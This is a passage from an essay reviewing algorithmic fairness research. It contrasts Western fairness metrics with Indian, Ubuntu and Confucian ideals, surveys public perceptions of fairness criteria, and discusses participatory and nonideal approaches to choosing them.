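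Among 138 FAccT papers from 2019 and 2020, Sambasivan and colleagues found only one that dealt substantially with a non-Western setting, a study of predictive policing in New Delhi. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) selected 95 studies from 1,722 search results and found that most came from the Global North, the world's richer countries. It probably overstates the Global North's share because it searched a single database and accepted only papers in English.

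We can't tell from these counts which values are missing. Researchers in Lagos or Boston could either defend or reject equalized odds. The people in the COMPAS records never said what they thought was fair. FAccT's philosophical papers discuss values most directly, but most would fall outside Septiandri and colleagues' sample because they contain no data about people.

### What the usual tests miss in India

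Sambasivan and colleagues provide more direct evidence from interviews with 36 experts, including computer scientists, activists, lawyers and sociologists. Each had 10 to 30 years of experience in social justice work or working with marginalised communities, and two-thirds lived in India. The hour-long interviews covered discrimination, data, law and how well standard fairness methods suit India. The researchers also studied news reports, policy documents and AI systems already in use.

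Many of their findings concern data. Half of India's population had no internet access. Most of those without it were women, rural people and Adivasis, the country's indigenous peoples. The data may also misrepresent people it does include, since women often borrow phones and male heads of household answer surveys on women's behalf. One interviewee had found that women took out loans in male relatives' names to avoid lenders' bias against women, then repaid the loans themselves.

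This last practice can reverse the ranking of women's and men's repayment rates in a lender's records. Suppose 100 women and 100 men borrow, and 90 of the women and 80 of the men repay. Sixty of the women borrow in a male relative's name, and all of them repay. Of the 40 who borrow in their own names, 30 repay. The records then show a repayment rate of 75% for women and 87.5% for men, although women repay more often. An auditor who tested for equalized odds or calibration would start from the wrong base rates.

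Methods for detecting discrimination in the US don't always work in India either. A US auditor may use postcodes as a sign of race, but many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. Surnames are more informative, since they often indicate caste or religion. Members of the Hijra community, a marginalised intersex and transgender group, often live together, so a model built on the assumption that a household is a family may flag them as frauds.

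The interviews also produced a different fairness ideal. Nearly all the experts brought up reservations, the quotas that India's constitution allows for groups such as Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest. Quotas differ from statistical parity. Dalits make up about 17% of the population, but suppose a college with 100 places has 1,000 applicants, of whom only 50 are Dalits because few Dalits finish school.

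| | Dalits admitted | Others admitted | Admission rate, Dalits | Admission rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 5 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 10% | 10% |
| Quota of 17 places | 17 of 50 | 83 of 950 | 34% | 8.7% |

Statistical parity compares applicants, so it does nothing for people the school system has already excluded. A reservation quota makes up for some of that exclusion, but a standard audit would count it as a large bias in favour of Dalits. Sambasivan and colleagues describe reservations as restorative, a way to repair centuries of subordination. They note that the US Supreme Court has banned various quotas, so a policy common in India could be unlawful in the United States.

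The interviews are good evidence about harms and faulty records, because the experts interviewed had seen both first-hand. They are weaker evidence about Indian values, because Sambasivan and colleagues chose people who work on behalf of the marginalised. The interviewees themselves described an opposing view. Indian technology companies say they hire on merit, and critics reply that what counts as merit depends on caste privilege. Americans have a similar argument about race, so it would be misleading to treat reservations as the Indian ideal and merit as the Western one.

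### Non-Western ideals

*How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) argues that fairness tests check whether a system fits Western ideals and present the result as universal. The paper offers no new data, and some of its examples concern gaps in coverage more than values. If speech software misunderstands a dialect, for example, an ordinary test of error rates would detect this once it included speakers of the dialect. Another example does involve a conflict of values, because a test may require a model to be fully transparent when a community regards some of its knowledge as its own and doesn't want to disclose it. Barcomb and colleagues also want tests to allow for a community refusing a system altogether.

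*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) compares how several traditions apply to AI systems that help decide on treatment for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Western medical ethics emphasises individual rights and impartial procedure, so a natural goal is to predict what the patient would have chosen, equally accurately for every group. In Confucian thought, fairness is harmony in relationships rather than impartial equality. A surrogate built on that view might look for a decision the whole family could accept. It would then predict a different outcome, and equal accuracy about the patient's own wishes would no longer show that it was fair.

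Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy, is the alternative that writers on AI discuss most. Its best-known maxim is that a person is a person through other persons. Emedolu and Okeke (2026), in *The Philosophical Foundation of Fairness in Machine Learning*, take it to mean that algorithms should put collective welfare first and reduce harm to vulnerable communities. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has developed Ubuntu into a moral theory. In a talk summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he proposed that an act is wrong if and only if it fails to honour those who can take part in communal relationships, which combine a sense of togetherness with solidarity. According to *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), people can use the theory to justify a choice in a dilemma on the grounds that the choice strengthens communal relationships or people's capacity for them.

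Sabelo Mhlambi, who has written on Ubuntu and AI, stresses Ubuntu's restorative side. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, he holds that nobody is beyond redemption and that everyone has a right to have their dignity restored. The report mentions Rwanda, where people who took part in the genocide returned to live beside those they had harmed.

These ideas would change a parole decision. Suppose a burglar has a 40% risk of reoffending and a parole board normally refuses anyone above 30%. Under the usual ideals, the board would refuse him and check that its errors fell evenly on each group. A board guided by Ubuntu would ask what he could do to repair the harm and who would help him return to ordinary life. It might release him to live with relatives on condition that he compensated his victims. Its model would predict which support helps people return successfully, and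 the board would treat a high risk score as a reason to provide more of it. The judge who refuses everyone would clearly be wrong, and no comparison between groups would be needed to show this.

Green similarly recommended supporting high-risk defendants instead of jailing them, but without relying on Ubuntu. This is consistent with *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, which also covers Metz's talk and remarks that Ubuntu can support the same intuition as Western theories for different reasons. For instance, Ubuntu implies that someone who can save only one person should save their mother rather than a stranger because of their long communal tie with her.

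Metz's *African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility* argues that utilitarians can't properly account for human dignity, group rights, self-sacrifice and putting family first. Putting family first would conflict with nearly every ideal of fairness in the field if it applied to institutions, since most people would call a loan officer who favored relatives corrupt.

Ubuntu has critics among scholars of African ethics. Oyowe (2013) argues that a theory that treats communal harmony as the most basic value can't properly support individual freedom and rights. In the parole case, releasing the burglar might reduce harmony if his neighbours refused to have him back, even though he had served a fair sentence. The feminist work discussed in the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) reworks Ubuntu to take account of power relations between men and women. For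 example, a board that asked a village whether to take back a violent husband might hear mainly from his friends.

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, finds that Ubuntu doesn't offer a clear and practicable framework for AI. Emedolu and Okeke's account supports this. They recommend African control over data, models that reflect local languages and cultures, and community involvement, but they don't state a criterion that a parole board or bank could fail to meet. Yilma also finds that African governments' AI policies rarely refer to Ubuntu, which is a reason not to treat it as the view of a whole continent.

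### Merit, group-blindness, desert and liberty

The ideals can be criticized as politically narrow regardless of geography. In *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017), Binns concluded that computer scientists use "fairness" as a placeholder for various egalitarian ideas about which inequalities to avoid or correct. Someone who cares more about merit, group-blindness, desert or liberty might feel left out, though how far the ideals exclude these values differs among the four.

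The ideals do include merit. Equal opportunity protects applicants who would repay, and a lender that applies a single cutoff to calibrated scores chooses the people it expects to perform best. But developers usually count good selection as accuracy, and then ask how much accuracy they must give up for fairness. Someone who thinks fairness means choosing the best candidate would say that this treats their ideal of fairness as something to give up for someone else's.

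Researchers who discuss group-blindness often reject it because other features can reveal a person's group. This is a good objection if the goal is to make results independent of group, but it doesn't refute the view that deciding by race is what's wrong. On that view, a lender who looks only at income and debts has treated everyone properly even if approval rates differ by race, and setting a separate cutoff for each race is itself discrimination. Fazelpour and Lipton, following Elizabeth Anderson, reply that race-blind policies may not bring about a race-blind society. That weakens the case for group-blindness as a means to such a society, but not the claim that people have a right to group-blind decisions now.

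Desert, or what a person deserves, appears in the argument that people who behave alike should fare alike. It also supports a more basic objection to risk scores: courts should punish people for what they did, not for what similar people did later. Equal error rates would not answer this objection because it is noncomparative, meaning that it doesn't depend on how others are treated. The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson is more moderate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts generalisations about groups if the decision-maker also considers how a person's own choices set them apart. A court could respect desert by capping the sentence for each offence, whatever the risk score.

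Liberty is the hardest of the four to find in the field. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that a distribution is just if people justly acquired what they have and freely exchanged it, whatever pattern results. A libertarian might therefore say that a private lender wrongs nobody by refusing a loan, because applicants have no claim on its money. Parity criteria all concern patterns of distribution, so none can represent this view. A libertarian auditor would instead check, for example, whether the lender deceived its customers or used their data without consent.

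Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to serve opposed political positions by writing down what each assumes about causes. In Lam's diagram, group membership influences merit, merit influences the data, and the data determine the decision. People disagree about why merit differs between groups. Lam suggests that the right tends to explain the difference by behaviour and personal traits, and the left by circumstances. Each policy that one side considers fair is a form of discrimination to the other:

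| Position | Policy | What opponents call it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Ignore group | Covert discrimination, because past injustice has lowered one group's measured merit |
| Left | Use group to offset disadvantage | Reverse discrimination, because the measured merit was accurate |
| Far left | Decide by lottery, or treat everyone the same | A bias towards the less qualified group |
| Far right | Favour the advantaged group | Overt discrimination |

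Lam says this ideological debate is largely missing from the research. What is missing is partly just the labels, because Friedler and colleagues and Binns had already set out very similar assumptions without labeling them left or right. But the diagram does help opponents see what they could investigate together. For example, two parties in a legislature that disagree about admissions could commission research into how much of a gap in grades comes from school funding.

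However, political disagreement is about more than causes. Someone may blame discrimination for the whole gap and still think it wrong to use race in admissions, or think the gap reflects effort and still want to help whoever is worst off. Lam also models how each policy works over time. In the model, group-blindness closes the gap in the long run, while affirmative action harms the group it was meant to help. These results come from the model's assumptions, such as that affirmative action creates dependence, rather than from data. A supporter of affirmative action could assume different causal relationships and get the opposite result.

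### Whether the origin of an ideal counts against it

The fairness criteria could be right even if a small group of Americans wrote most of them. People can accept or reject an argument regardless of who thought of it. Metz relies on this when he says that his African values will also appeal to people from other moral traditions. If he is right about arguments based on Ubuntu, then an argument based on US civil rights law can also persuade people in other countries, such as India.

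A value also doesn't deserve a place in the ideals just because researchers have neglected it. Sambasivan and colleagues list purity among the moral ideas that Western researchers may overlook, but people have long used ideas about purity to justify treating Dalits as untouchable. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the movement against caste, appealed to social justice to oppose a tradition of his own country. Developers who adopted the dominant local values might side with the people he opposed.

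Where an ideal comes from is still evidence of what it may leave out, because people who live similar lives tend to overlook the same things. A researcher who has never shared a phone may not notice that a data set assumes one user per number. This is a reason to test an ideal in new places before relying on it there, but not to reject it in advance.

Another reply is that principles can be universal while their application is local. Nepomuceno and Petrillo, for example, call fairness a universal concept that societies interpret differently. This approach works well for many of the problems in India. An auditor there can keep equal opportunity as the principle, add caste to the list of groups, use surnames instead of postcodes, and find out who really took out each loan.

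"Give people their due" may be a universal principle, but it helps less when the traditions disagree about the decision itself. It doesn't settle whether a college should adopt a quota, or whether a hospital should follow the patient's wishes or the family's. Barcomb and colleagues suggest that tests record such disagreements instead of assuming one correct answer, but the hospital still has to choose whose wishes to follow. It could ask patients in advance whether they want their families to decide, and many who value family harmony would say yes. However, the decision would then still rest on the patient's own choice, which is the Western ideal.

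## What the public and affected people count as fair

Many critics of the usual ideals want the people a system affects to help choose its ideal of fairness. Researchers have used surveys, experiments and workshops to ask these people, and the general public, what they consider fair. The answers depend heavily on whom the researchers ask and what they show them.

### Which criterion matches people's judgements

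*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* by Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), which Cooper criticised for its unstated moral assumptions, was one of the first studies to compare formal criteria with public opinion. The researchers asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge predictions of crime and another 100 to judge predictions of skin cancer.

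Each participant saw up to 20 comparisons. Each comparison showed ten invented people, with their race, sex and true outcome, and two equally accurate algorithms' predictions about them. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and explained why. A program used each participant's earlier answers to select the next comparison, and estimated which of four criteria best fitted their choices.

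| Best-fitting criterion (likelihood above 80%) | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates of positive predictions (statistical parity) | 80% | 73% |
| Equal overall error rates | 0% | 3% |
| Equal shares of wrong predictions among the positive ones | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| None | 14% | 24% |

The researchers had expected most people to favour equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine, and were wrong about both. But participants may have judged what was easiest to see, because statistical parity is the only one of the four criteria that people can check without the true outcomes. One typical participant objected that an algorithm predicted that only Black women would reoffend, and did not mention whether the predictions were correct. When the researchers showed the figures for all four criteria to another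 20 people per scenario, statistical parity still fitted the responses of 17 people for crime, but only 9 for cancer.

In a separate question, participants chose among three algorithms. The first was 89% accurate for women and 99% for men, the second 90% and 92%, and the third 86% for both. More people prioritized accuracy when mistakes could lead to deaths or years in jail than when mistakes concerned flu symptoms or the amount of bail. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as a preference for accuracy over equality. It is also a rejection of levelling down, because the equal algorithm is less accurate for both sexes than the first.

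Participants in other studies preferred other criteria. In a survey about bail by Harrison and colleagues, respondents preferred equal false positive rates. Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people about predicting child maltreatment and found a slight preference for equalized odds.

### Differences between countries

In *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of four countries. They explained statistical parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and "quantitative parity", which gives each group the same number of positive decisions regardless of how many of its members apply. Respondents chose the most suitable criterion for hiring salespeople, for giving awards to employees, and for giving awards to art students, some of whom had artists as parents.

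| Country | Passed the comprehension check | Criterion chosen most often |
|---|---|---|
| China | 512 of 1,000 | Equalized odds |
| France | 241 of 1,000 | Quantitative parity |
| Japan | 496 of 1,000 | Equal opportunity |
| United States | 284 of 1,000 | Equal opportunity |

Respondents' choices varied more by country than by gender or religion. Between 30% and 40% of respondents chose the same criterion for all three situations, compared with about 6% if they had picked at random from the four criteria. Many people therefore seem to apply the same view of fairness across settings, at least when these are all competitions for jobs or prizes.

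Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the French result reflects the country's efforts to balance the numbers of men and women in employment. They add that people may have chosen quantitative parity because it is the easiest criterion to understand or because it was first on the list. The last explanation is a serious possibility, because respondents could pass the check by answering four of eight questions correctly. If every question had four options, someone guessing would pass about 11% of the time. If everyone who failed in France was guessing, about 100 of the 241 who passed were probably guessing too. The English questionnaire printed with the paper also explains statistical parity in the words it uses for quantitative parity, which probably made the two harder to tell apart.

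### Algorithms that openly favour a group

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, studied reactions to systems like those that supporters of algorithmic reparation propose. They ran two experiments with US residents, one about hiring (598 people) and one about bail (595 people). Each participant read about one of four algorithms:

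- An "affirmative" algorithm, which was more likely to recommend members of historically marginalised groups than similar people from other groups.
- A "discriminatory" algorithm, which did the same for historically privileged groups.
- A "fair" algorithm, which was equally likely to recommend people whatever their group.
- A control algorithm, about which they learned nothing concerning groups.

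Participants did not see these labels. They rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, and how far they trusted and supported it.

The fair algorithm did better than the affirmative and discriminatory ones on every measure in both experiments. In the hiring experiment, the affirmative algorithm did better than the discriminatory one, but in the bail experiment people rated the two equally low.

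In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more, although the researchers report no such trend in how fair they thought it was. In bail decisions, non-white participants rated the affirmative algorithm higher than white participants did on all four measures. Both effects were small. By the study's measure of effect size, differences between the algorithms accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in fairness ratings, while the extra effect of politics or race accounted for about 2%. Liberals and conservatives rated the fair algorithm alike.

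The researchers also told some participants that companies or courts had long mistreated marginalised groups. This made no detectable difference to their ratings, which gives little support to the expectation that people will favour reparative systems once they hear about past injustice. The comparison is less reliable in the hiring experiment than in the bail experiment, because the researchers recruited the hiring participants who were given this information a week after the others.

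When participants were asked which groups came to mind as marginalised, 82% named racial minorities, 23% named women (or occasionally men), 16% named poor people and 13% named LGBTQ people. Liberals were more likely to name most of these groups. Lima and colleagues conclude that people disagree about affirmative algorithms because they disagree about who is marginalised. That is plausible, but the study shows only that views on both questions vary with politics. A person can believe that a group has suffered injustice and still object to giving it priority.

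The support for the fair algorithm is also hard to interpret. Participants read that it treated everyone equally, which few people would oppose, but did not see its results. Someone who liked the description might change their mind if they learned that the algorithm approved one group half as often as another.

### Differences that people accept

Hedden's coin example showed that an algorithm can hold everyone to the same standard and still make more mistakes about one group. When groups' risks are distributed differently, a single cutoff produces different error rates, a problem statisticians call infra-marginality.

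Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested whether people who know of a difference between groups still want equal results. Their survey described a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model built only from Race A's data was 88% accurate, a model built only from Race B's data was 78% accurate, and there was three times as much data for Race A. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

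| Final system | Accuracy, Race A | Accuracy, Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Both match the better result | 88% | 88% |
| Both get the average | 83% | 83% |
| Each keeps its own result | 88% | 78% |

The 28 questions varied the accuracies and the amounts of data. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred systems that treated the races equally. When they knew nothing about the separate models, they preferred the system that matched the better result. When the separate models differed, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. Its lead over the average system was statistically significant, but its lead over the system that matched the better result was less certain.

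It would be strange to consider 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B fairer than 88% for both, since the equal system helps Race B without making Race A worse off. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that any hospital could build the equal system.

When Race A had more data and higher accuracy, participants did not clearly prefer any system. When Race A had more data but lower accuracy, they mostly preferred to keep the difference in accuracy. They seem to have been more willing to accept a gap if the task was harder for one group than if someone had collected too little data about that group.

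The study tests infra-marginality only indirectly, because participants saw neither the groups' risks nor a common cutoff. The researchers used accuracy instead because they feared base rates would confuse people. The participants also weren't typical of the public. The researchers recruited them through a computer science department's mailing lists, student residences and data science groups on LinkedIn, and kept only 85 of the 380 people who started. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, reports that younger, better-educated and male respondents tend to see automated decisions as fairer than others do. Samples like this one may therefore miss some discontent.

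### Concerns that a list of criteria leaves out

People who choose from a list can't raise a concern that isn't on it. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), 18 people described fairness in credit rating in their own words and devised criteria for both how a system should reach decisions and the results. The 26 people without AI expertise in *I think this is fair* (2025) also wanted customised metrics, but the researchers' software could not turn their ideas into working formulas.

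*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with employees of Kiva, a US nonprofit through which members of the public lend money, usually $25 at a time, to people with little access to finance. Kiva's software recommends loans to lenders, so it influences which borrowers get funded. Nine employees from five departments took part in three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025. They discussed how to make search results fair for new lenders and personalised emails fair for existing ones.

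The researchers grouped the employees' concerns and found that they fitted organisational justice, an existing framework for how people judge the decisions of their employers. It has three parts:

- Distributive justice concerns outcomes, such as which countries' borrowers get funded. Employees were unsure what to measure even here. One wondered whether it would be fair for all loans posted on the same day to be funded at the same speed.
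- Procedural justice concerns how an organisation reaches its decisions. One employee asked how far Kiva should "play God" by promoting certain loans instead of giving lenders filters and letting them choose. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as farmers' markets do with stalls.
- Interactional justice concerns how an organisation treats and portrays people, and what it tells them. Employees worried that lenders favour borrowers with a large, clear photograph of a smiling face. They also wanted to explain borrowers' circumstances without overwhelming lenders with information.

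Comparing funding rates would address only the first part. It might show that some borrowers are funded less often, but not that Kiva had presented them without dignity or changed its ranking without explanation. The researchers therefore propose tracking measures such as the features of photographs, the share of lenders who rely on recommendations, and users' opinions of the tools.

These indicators don't determine how to weigh one part of justice against another. Participants in each workshop agreed on three indicators, but not on an overall assessment. One of the most popular was the number of lenders who become regular users. Employees argued that more borrowers get funded when lenders return. This does increase the total, but the same borrowers could still keep missing out. The indicator also suits Kiva as a business. No borrowers or lenders took part, because of privacy rules and the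 difficulty of reaching people in so many countries. The workshops are good evidence that fairness concerns extend beyond distribution, but not of what borrowers care about most.

### What opinions can show about an ideal

A survey can show what people consider fair, but concluding that they are right requires a further moral premise, as Cooper pointed out about Srivastava and colleagues. Opinions can still be relevant to an ideal without that premise. Some authors base their criteria on intuitions, and a survey can test whether most people share them. Philosophers also treat intuitions about cases as evidence. If a reader's sense that Hedden's coin algorithm is fair counts against equal error rates as a criterion of fairness, the considered judgements of several hundred people about a case they understand should also count as some evidence.

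The most useful evidence may be that participants in Tong and colleagues' study responded to the apparent cause of a gap as well as its size. Parity criteria don't consider causes. The finding therefore gives some support to ideals that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable causes, such as path-specific causal criteria, though it doesn't determine which causes are acceptable.

### Letting affected people decide

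Another reason to consult people is that they have a right to a say, whether or not they are likely to be correct. Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that choosing a criterion is a political question before it is a technical one. No algorithm can satisfy all the popular criteria, and satisfying one may mean giving up some accuracy or another good, such as public safety, so every choice favours some people's interests over others'. Reasonable people will keep disagreeing about which choice is right, and no agreed principle is detailed enough to settle this. Wong concludes that in a democracy, the people a decision significantly affects should help make it.

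Wong adapts a procedure called accountability for reasonableness, which Daniels and Sabin designed for deciding which treatments a health system will pay for. It has four conditions:

1. Publicity. The organisation publishes its choice of criterion and the reasons for it. Wong adds that it must explain in plain language whom the system will affect, and who stands to gain or lose.
2. Relevance. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people looking for terms of cooperation would accept as relevant. Including many kinds of affected people helps to test this.
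3. Revision and appeals. People can challenge the choice, and the organisation can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
4. Regulation. A public body makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

Northpointe went some way towards the first condition when it explained its criterion after ProPublica's criticism.

Critics objected that the second condition doesn't say who counts as fair-minded. Wong favours a replacement by Badano, under which decision-makers must look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. In practice, they judge each option by how acceptable it is to the people who find it least acceptable, and choose the option that is most acceptable by that measure. A hospital could not justify a policy to patients whose cancers it will miss by citing overall efficiency alone.

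The replacement still leaves hard cases open. In the hospital example, model K finds 92% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B, while model M finds 84% and 76%. Group B can complain that K finds six fewer of every 100 cancers in the group than M would, and group A can complain that M finds eight fewer than K would. If the size of the loss determines the strength of a complaint, the hospital should choose K. If a complaint is stronger when it comes from the group that is worse off, the hospital may have to choose M. Wong accepts that the condition can't decide between competing claims by itself, and values it for limiting the reasons people may give.

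This procedure differs from the vote held by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who asked people which features an algorithm could fairly use and designed the algorithm accordingly. Wong objects that a vote adds up preferences without any exchange of reasons, so the winners don't have to answer the people who lose.

*EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) used a process closer to deliberation. Eighteen people without AI knowledge, playing loan applicants, learned about eight fairness metrics and each picked their favourite three. They then met in teams to negotiate a shared choice. The researchers report that the process helped people express their preferences and work through disagreements. But none of the participants stood to lose a real loan, which may have made it easier to compromise.

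### Unjust and uninformed opinions

A common objection to letting people decide what is fair is that the majority may be unjust. In the bail experiment by Lima and colleagues, non-white participants were more favourable to the affirmative algorithm, but two-thirds of the participants in the two experiments were white. A vote could easily have gone against the people most exposed to racial injustice in the courts. That wouldn't prove the majority wrong, but it shows why voting is a poor way to take account of a minority's complaint.

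Wong's procedure is better protected, because the majority would have to give reasons that the minority could accept. But part of this protection comes from Wong's assumption that the interests and preferences people bring to the discussion are morally justifiable. Someone must therefore first exclude the unjustifiable ones, such as a demand that lenders favour the dominant caste, and needs a standard of justice to do it. People can use the procedure to choose between acceptable ideals of fairness, but it can't replace all of them.

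People may also misunderstand what they are choosing. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard showing four fairness metrics for a system that matches people with job vacancies. The median score on a test of their understanding of the dashboard was 40% before they carried out tasks with it and 43% afterwards. Participants who felt that they understood it scored only slightly better. Confidence was more closely associated with having seen fairness metrics before than with test scores, and having seen them before made little difference to the score. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

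The low scores don't mean that people can't understand fairness, because most of the marks concerned the dashboard's overall score, which combines the four metrics, and participants spent only about 17 minutes on the tasks. Even so, 42 of the 70 correctly named the group that the system treated worst, and how well they had understood the metrics did not predict who succeeded. The metrics can also confuse specialists. The paper gives the belief that a high "impact ratio" is a sign of fairness as an example of a misunderstanding, but that belief would be correct by the paper's own definition.

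Verheyden and colleagues warn that confident but mistaken people could lead a group discussion to the wrong conclusion, and suggest giving more weight to people who pass a short test of understanding. This would reduce one injustice but risk another, because those who do badly on the test may be the people with the least education, who are often the ones a credit or hiring system treats worst. US states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. It would be safer to use the test to find out which explanations people have not understood, and to improve them before anyone decides.

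## The case for starting from actual injustice

Participants in fairness surveys mostly choose between descriptions of a fair system. Supporters of nonideal theory start instead with something that has gone wrong in an actual system. They ask what caused it, what would fix it and who should act, without first requiring agreement on what perfect fairness would be.

### Three objections to starting from an ideal

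The philosopher Charles Mills objected in 2005 that ideal theorists falsely assume that nearly everyone behaves justly, and so leave out what he called "actual historic oppression and its legacy in the present". As Sahlgren points out, Mills was criticising their assumptions about the world, not their use of values as such. Suppose that earlier lenders refused mortgages to Black families, whose children therefore inherited no houses. A lender today checks that applicants with equal savings get equal treatment. Its rule would be fair if everyone had started with the same chances, but this check cannot show whether they did.

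The economist Amartya Sen argued that a description of perfect justice is neither sufficient nor necessary for choosing between real options. It isn't sufficient because two options can fall short of perfection in different ways. A perfect screening model would find every cancer, but knowing this doesn't tell a hospital whether detection rates of 92% and 70% in its two patient groups are better than rates of 84% and 76%. It isn't necessary because people can compare options directly. A hospital can judge that rates of 84% and 76% are better than 70% in both groups, other things being equal, without knowing what a perfect model would be like.

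Moving closer to an ideal in one respect can make things worse. *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) illustrates this with privacy. People in a perfectly just society might have no secrets from one another, but abolishing privacy now, while power is so unequal, would probably create new injustices. Pattison also reports a "redundancy" objection. If philosophers identify the ideal society by asking which one best realises certain values, everyone else can use those values to compare actual societies without the ideal.

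Elizabeth Anderson, whose account of hierarchy Kong adopts, keeps ideals but uses them differently. Fazelpour and Lipton take much of their argument from her 2010 book *The Imperative of Integration*. Anderson treats an ideal as a hypothesis about what would solve a problem, so practical results can count against it. For an ideal theorist they can't, because the ideal is the standard for judging practice. Suppose rural residents complain that they can't get credit, and lenders respond by equalising approval rates. Five years later, many of the new borrowers have defaulted and nobody will lend to them. On Anderson's view, this is a reason to revise the ideal of equal approval rates, and not just the way lenders applied it.

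### Fair machine learning as small-scale ideal theory

Fazelpour and Lipton apply these objections to most technical work on fairness, which they regard as small-scale ideal theory. They think this approach overlooks complaints that don't involve comparison, and they make three other criticisms.

Treating parity as the ideal distorts harms. Most parity metrics are symmetrical, so a gap of ten points counts the same whichever group is ahead. That suits a measure of income inequality, where it doesn't matter who is rich, but not a measure of discrimination. In US higher education, statistical parity fails between white and East Asian students and between white and Black students. East Asian students are ahead of white students despite past discrimination against them, whereas Black students are behind largely because of discrimination. A college that aimed for parity between all groups would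 try to remove both gaps in the same way.

Fazelpour and Lipton's second charge is that researchers who ignore causes choose misguided remedies. Their main example comes from work by Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley on techniques that combine the ideal of not using gender with the ideal of accepting men and women at the same rate. To achieve both, a model has to favour features more common among women, even irrelevant ones such as hair length. On records from a graduate programme in computer science, such a model favoured applicants to subfields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalised applicants to male-dominated ones, such as machine learning.

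Suppose, using invented numbers, that a department has 60 places and that men and women who apply to the same subfield are equally qualified. At first, the department admits 10% of applicants in human-computer interaction and 25% in machine learning.

| | Applicants | Admitted at first | Admitted under enforced parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, human-computer interaction | 60 | 6 | 12 |
| Men, human-computer interaction | 40 | 4 | 8 |
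| Women, machine learning | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| Men, machine learning | 160 | 40 | 32 |
| All women | 100 | 16 | 20 |
| All men | 200 | 44 | 40 |

A model that can't use gender has to treat men and women in the same subfield alike. With these applicants, it can equalise the overall admission rates only by admitting 20% in each subfield. More women get into human-computer interaction, but the number admitted to machine learning, where they make up the smaller share of students, falls from ten to eight. Fazelpour and Lipton warn that such a policy would also encourage future female applicants to choose the subfields where women are already well represented.

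If the department were allowed to consider gender, it could reach the same totals by admitting four more women and four fewer men in machine learning. Or it could find out why so few women apply there and work on the causes. The case is strong evidence against enforcing this pair of criteria without looking at their effects, but weaker evidence against ideals in general, because the department's first decisions already satisfied another ideal, equal admission rates within each subfield. To know whether that ideal is right, the department would need to know what keeps women out of machine learning, which is the sort of fact Fazelpour and Lipton want researchers to investigate.

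Their third charge is that metrics don't assign responsibility. If schooling explains part of a gap in hiring between men and women, even a causal metric doesn't specify how much of the gap the employer should close. Fazelpour and Lipton similarly take the impossibility theorems to show that no single decision-maker can end every disparity at once, not that fairness is impossible. A lender, for example, controls its own decisions but not the base rates, which result from what many other people have done. A company can also use one metric to avoid the question of responsibility. The hiring platform Pymetrics called its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" after testing only for statistical parity.

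Fazelpour and Lipton want researchers to work out what causes an injustice, then judge each remedy by its long-term effects on everyone involved, not just by the model's statistics. They acknowledge that this takes many value judgements, such as when a decision-maker should intervene in a disparity it didn't cause. In *Algorithmic Realism*, published the same year, Green and Viljoen (2020) also urged computer scientists to take account of the realities of social life. They drew on the legal realists, who had called on lawyers to study how law works in practice.

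### Six nonideal approaches

"Nonideal" can mean several things, and Sahlgren distinguishes six approaches:

- Negativist: look for particular wrongs and remove their causes, without first defining fairness. Hutchinson and Mitchell, for example, urged researchers to put less effort into formalising fairness and more into explaining what makes models unfair.
- Comparativist: rank the options that are available. Lee and Floridi proposed comparing a model with the process it would replace. A lender could then adopt a model that wrongly refuses fewer people in every group than its loan officers do, even if a gap between groups remained.
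- Transitional: keep the ideal as a long-term target and plan the steps towards it. A lender might narrow the permitted gap every year and monitor the model while it runs, checking that no early step harms the people it was meant to help.
- Avoiding "upstream" idealisation: take account of past injustice and its effects on the data. Algorithmic reparation, which would adjust scores in favour of people whom society has deprived, is an example.
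- Avoiding "downstream" idealisation: follow what happens after the prediction. A court could check whether judges misread a risk tool's scores or add biases of their own.
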